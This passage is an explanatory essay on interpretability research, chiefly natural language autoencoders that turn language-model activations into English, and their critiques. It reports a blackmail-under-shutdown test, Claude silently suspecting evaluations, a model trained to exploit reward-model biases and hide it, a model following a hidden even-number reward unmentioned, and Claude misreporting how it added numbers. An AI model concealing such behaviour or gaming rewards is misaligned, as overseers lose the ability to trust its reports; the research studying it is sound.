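Multilingual models provide striking evidence that features resemble words of an inner language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These activated a feature for largeness, which other features then turned into a word in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

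The researchers also changed the parts of this process separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt it was answering. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". This is good evidence that the model uses the shared features, although the researchers had to make the synonym features several times stronger than normal.

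In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of shared structure in models they had trained without any English. This suggests that the shared vocabulary is not simply English, even though English dominates the training data of most models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models can use the same internal circuit for a grammatical process that English and Chinese share.

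Anthropic concludes that Claude sometimes thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, which suggests "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" Fodor would have agreed with part of this, since a feature for smallness that works in English, French and Chinese seems to have the abstract content he had in mind.

But Fodor also required a grammar. An airport sign with a picture of a suitcase means the same to travellers from London, Paris and Beijing, but it isn't a sentence. Similarly, features shared across languages show that a model's representations are abstract, but not that they have the format of a language. A list of active features has no grammar. If "dog", "bites" and "man" are active, the list doesn't show who bit whom, a problem that Smolensky's tensor products solve.

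The experiments on opposites come closer to what Fodor wanted. "Opposite" works like an operation that the model can apply to "small" or to "hot", much as a predicate applies to different arguments in a sentence. But if the model has something like a grammar, it must lie in how features act on one another, which a dictionary does not record. Anthropic traced some of these connections, but says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. A person needed several hours to understand the connections for a prompt of a few dozen words.

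### From concepts to beliefs

Chalmers thinks we usually want to know more about an AI system than which concepts are active. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the complete sentence would still not be enough, because the system might have it as a goal, believe it or suppose it for the sake of argument.

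Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain are different attitudes to the same proposition, a claim that can be true or false. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of reading these attitudes off a system's inner workings. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would record an AI's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move.

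The log could not include everything a system believes, because the trivial beliefs would be endless, as with Dennett's grains of salt. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or searching for those that meet some condition. He also thinks a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. He counts map-like states as attitudes in a broad sense, and says even a thermostat has something like a goal.

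Sparse autoencoders have a great advantage for this project because nobody has to list the possible thoughts in advance. But they mostly find concepts. A few features may stand for whole propositions, such as one that seems to mean that a piece of code is unsafe. Chalmers thinks that every proposition cannot have its own feature, and a simple calculation supports this view. With 1,000 people, there are 999,000 propositions of the form "X loves Y". With 100 verbs in place of "loves", there are nearly 100 million, about three times the number of entries in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

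A thought log would have to combine concepts into propositions. Chalmers suggests using autoencoders to find the concepts and another method to find which belong together. Jiahai Feng and colleagues had already built probes that find names and countries in a model's activations, work out how they are paired, and output statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". These probes work only for a few kinds of statement chosen in advance.

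Attitudes are harder still. Some features might stand for uncertainty or for having a goal, but published work had not clearly shown this when Chalmers was writing. It is also easy to mistake a feature for a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept of it, and the same may be true of the model.

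Experiments can sometimes show how a model uses a concept. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is, features for Texas become active before it answers "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it used the concept of Texas as an intermediate step. We can put that step into words, as "Dallas is in Texas", because we know the question. The same concepts would presumably be active if the model were reading that Dallas is not in Texas.

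A concept log for Sam the art critic would be similarly ambiguous. If "my son", "painting" and "bad" all became active at an exhibition, Sam might be thinking that his son's painting is bad, or that only a fool would call it bad, or he might be worrying that a rival critic will.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is already in sentences, some of which state goals or probabilities. Chalmers considers using it as a thought log, but points out that it is often incomplete or false. Anthropic found an example when Claude added 36 and 59. Claude worked out a rough total and the exact last digit in parallel, but when asked how it had got 95, it described adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

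## Activations translated into English

Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows why researchers can't simply ask a model what it is thinking. Several methods put a model's activations into words instead. The simplest, the logit lens, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one, and lists the words the model would then be most likely to write next. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts an activation into another run of a language model and prompts that model to put the activation's content into words. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

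To train an activation oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, such as what instructions a model has received. Nobody has a list of a model's unspoken thoughts, so the oracle has to generalise from easier questions, which it doesn't always do successfully. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that one oracle did little better than chance at telling which of two answers a model was about to give.

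In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that doesn't need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They count a description as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

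### Describing and rebuilding

The copy that writes descriptions, the verbaliser, receives the activation at a point in its prompt where it would normally receive a word. The copy that rebuilds activations, the reconstructor, sees only the description. Let h be the original activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's output. Training tries to make this error as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

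L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The error is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns from pairs of descriptions and activations, like any network trained to predict numbers. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with training making it more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to small errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

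FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean. A reconstructor that always output the mean, whatever the description, would score 0. One with an average squared error of 0.15 would score 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many pieces of text and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stops. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training, which used no summaries, raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude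 models.

### Why a false description can score well

A description affects the error only through the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) when it reads about cats and (0, 1) when it reads about dogs. A verbaliser that writes "dogs" for the first and "cats" for the second is always wrong. But if the reconstructor learns to turn "dogs" into (1, 0) and "cats" into (0, 1), the error is zero.

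In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this. If the verbaliser starts using its words to mean different things, and the reconstructor undoes the change, every reconstruction score stays the same. But someone who reads the descriptions as ordinary English will get different and possibly false information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The warm start gets the verbaliser to write English, and a penalty for straying too far from its early style keeps it doing so.

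Neither guarantees that the English is true. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who started an autoencoder off with implausible claims instead of sensible summaries. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as the standard version, but a judge found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

### A rhyme, a reward and replies in Russian

Because a good reconstruction score is not enough, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their descriptions in other ways. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned its rhyme.

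The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations. The researchers scaled the difference between the two and added it to the model's own activation at the end of the line. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

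The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a change of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a push towards "mouse" might make a model write about a mouse regardless of what it had planned.

Another experiment partly deals with this. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered it in a random direction. Unlike the "mouse" edit, this one did not contain the answer they were hoping for. However,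 Claude's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The most convincing case involved a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions likewise kept mentioning the language the model later used and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

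This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some of the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. From the descriptions, they had learned of something nobody was looking for, and they could check it without relying on the autoencoder.

### Unspoken suspicions

Anthropic also uses the method to check whether Claude suspects it is being tested. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and researchers see whether it blackmails the engineer. In one run, Claude did not attempt blackmail and did not mention any suspicion of a test in its written reasoning. But one description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

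To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of Claude's responses and had another model check the descriptions for signs of suspicion. If they found any, they counted the whole transcript as suspicious. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the individual figures:

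| Setting | Transcripts with signs of suspicion |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The measure also responded to interventions as the researchers expected. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking of a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one.

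The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on the number of positions. If each description independently had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 5% of unsuspicious transcripts would count as suspicious with 50 positions (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and about 1% with ten. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than this, at least in ordinary text, though they could be more common in text that reads like an exam. The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test it found less than Claude had openly stated, partly because the 50 positions often missed the short passage containing the statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

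### An audit with a known answer

Nobody can check what Claude suspected, so the researchers also tested a model whose hidden behavior they already knew. It was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training had taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

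An auditor, itself an AI agent, had to discover why the model behaved strangely. Without access to the training data, it succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time if it could use a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time if it couldn't, even with other tools such as a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions of the model's activations that referred to known biases of reward models.

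The autoencoder's own training data did not mention the Oxford study, but the researchers had made the verbaliser from a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on text about the study. The verbaliser might therefore have drawn the idea from that earlier training instead of from the activations. However, verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although they started from the same model. So a verbaliser's output depended at least partly on the activations it was given.

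### Right theme, wrong details

Many descriptions contain confabulations, specific statements that are false. In the rhyme experiment, the verbaliser quoted a phrase about "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were true more often than names and quotations, and that claims were also more likely to be true if they reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes.

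Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description correctly conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

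These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a correct description of a planned rhyme would presumably count as unsupported if the rhyme wasn't in the text yet. Despite their errors, the descriptions were useful enough that another model that read only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

A false detail can survive training because it helps the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, mentioning a king who isn't in the passage can still point the reconstructor towards Korean history. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training in their Claude models, but it rose as the reconstruction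 improved when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models.

The verbaliser can also get no reward for including true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, at a distance of 1 from the centre. A description that places it on the north–south line rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still pick one direction. If it picks north, its squared error is 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the description, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

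Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possibilities. It reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with little change in the descriptions' usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing so briefly at the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

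### Is it only restating the text?

An activation almost certainly determines the whole text that produced it. A verbaliser could therefore recover the text and comment on it, as any reader could, without revealing anything about the model.

In September 2025, before natural language autoencoders existed, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They tested Patchscopes and a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations, with questions such as what currency a country uses. The trained verbaliser averaged 64% correct with activations from a Llama model. Llama itself also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. In another test, they trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations and had Llama answer from the rebuilt text. This matched or beat the verbaliser on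 four of the six kinds of question.

They then made up people with imaginary countries and favourite foods, and trained models on their biographies. The table shows how often the trained verbaliser answered correctly.

| Who had learned about the people | Country | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model being read | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| Only the verbaliser | 12% | 45% | 28% |

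The first row comes from an earlier version of the test, with fewer people and more possible answers. A verbaliser that reported only what was in the activations would do well in the first row and badly in the last. This one did the opposite, using facts it had learned itself to answer questions about people the other model had no information on. The language models in brain decoders also fill in what a scan doesn't show, but a verbaliser's additions are harder to notice because both models may have learned the same facts.

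The best reply comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used three copies of each of four open models. Each copy had learned to hint at one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever stating it. They gave the three copies of each model the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied the verbaliser that Anthropic had trained for the original model.

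When the text was identical for all three copies, 12% to 25% of the descriptions included the copy's own secret word, and at most 2.8% included another copy's. A verbaliser that only restated the text would have described all three copies the same way. The verbaliser also couldn't have learned the words in training, which came before the copies had them. This is good evidence that the method can read something from a model that isn't in the text. But a secret word that affects everything a model writes is probably much easier to find than a passing thought.

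Bazzani and Mossing offer a different reply. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the information. Qwen couldn't use that information when asked, and the verbaliser made it usable. In such cases, the descriptions show that a model has picked up more from a text than it can report.

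### Rebuilding the text on purpose

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use restatement deliberately. Their method, AVPO, first tries to rebuild the source text from a single activation. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check the rebuilt text to see whether the information was missing or the second model misread it.

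Zhao and colleagues had the part that rebuilds the text generate eight versions for each activation. They trained it to produce more versions like those that led to better answers and kept more of the right names and numbers. Their method, AVPO, scored up to 17.1 percentage points higher than the best of five earlier methods on the gist of a text, and up to 9.3 points higher on details.

AVPO also made up less. On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, it gave a false name for 10% of patients, while three methods trained to answer questions directly did so for 87% to 99%. But it got the name right only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided mistakes by leaving names out.

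This is a more trustworthy way to find out what a model has read, but it isn't designed to show how the model interpreted it. An ideal version would return the same text for all three copies in the secret-word experiment, so the text wouldn't reveal the secret.

### Identifying without explaining

Even a description that comes from the activation may not explain what the activation does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description with two parts: the state is active for words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those two words. If so, replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would barely change the score.

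The same could happen with Sam the art critic. Suppose a scientist had a natural language autoencoder for Sam's brain, and it produced the description "praising his son's seascape, which he secretly thinks is bad". The words about the seascape would probably be enough to rebuild most of the brain state. Replacing "secretly thinks is bad" with "sincerely admires" might barely affect the score, even though Sam's real opinion is the only thing the scientist wants to know.

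Denamganaï tested something close to this. For each of about 95 conversations with two open models, he had a language model write a true account and several false ones that differed in one or two details. A judge then tried to pick the true account using only a description of an activation from the conversation. Denamganaï scaled the scores so that 0% was the result with shuffled descriptions and 100% was a perfect result. The judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, but at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. Yet the first model's descriptions were quite good for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58% or more.

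Those accounts were about what the conversations contained. Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions revealed a fact about the model's own processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe could find this in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is worrying because an auditor would use the method to find this kind of fact.

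Šekrst and Geld also doubt that the steering experiments show what Claude believes. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised", the model may have reacted as it would to a new instruction in its prompt. The state would still be a cause of the answer, but it might be a belief, a memory of the instructions or just a tendency to give even numbers. Similarly, they argue that a state can be more active in tests and less active after realistic rewriting without Claude having the thought "I am being tested", because the state might register only that a text is artificial or formatted like a benchmark.

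They are right that a reconstruction score can't settle such questions. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for independent evidence, as they did with the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld answer that this evidence is hardest to get where it matters most, because nobody knows in advance what a deceptive model is hiding. As a partial solution, they suggest editing one clause of a description and seeing whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, nothing supports the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and check whether its behaviour changes in the way the clause implies. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand what the model is hiding, though for a clause like "which he sincerely admires" it may be hard to say what behaviour to expect.

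### Translation or description?

Anthropic describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and the researchers call its output a translation. If activations contained sentences of an inner language, the verbaliser might be translating them the way a person translates French. Or training might have imposed English as a code on something that isn't like a sentence.

The reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meanings of the words in the descriptions, not on an arbitrary code like the one in which "dogs" meant cats. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï did find signs of a private code in one of the two autoencoders he studied, but the code was not the main reason that autoencoder's descriptions failed to separate true accounts from false ones.

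The English can have its usual meaning without being a translation. One person could learn to describe photographs well enough for another to redraw them, even though photographs aren't made of sentences. Like the sentence decoders for brain scans, a natural language autoencoder could work even if the activations it describes are more like a map or a picture.

The descriptions sometimes convey who did what to whom, which a list of active concepts cannot. Lek and colleagues tested them with pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". In tests of this kind, a judge typically rated the right answer 3 to 11 times more probable after reading the description of the right text than after reading the description of the other text in the pair. But a photograph can also show who is handing a book to whom. Shuffling the points in a description also did little harm, so their order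 hardly matters. The descriptions read more like a set of remarks about a scene than like a translated passage.

A translation should also be reasonably complete. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and even a small part of the variance can matter a great deal. If the presence of a "not" accounted for 0.1% of it, a verbaliser that always left the word out would score 0.699 instead of 0.7. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can lose useful content while reconstruction is still improving. Early in training, the descriptions became better at revealing the methods a model was using to solve maths problems, but later they became worse at it.

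Much of the descriptions' wording comes from the warm start. Its summaries came from a model that researchers had asked to imagine what another model was thinking, so it is not surprising that some of the later descriptions sound like thoughts. "This feels like a constructed scenario" may be a fair way to put the state of Claude's activations into words, but the word "feels" is not evidence that Claude felt anything. But when a description contained the secret word "moon", the word must have come from the activation, because neither the prompt nor the warm start could have supplied it.
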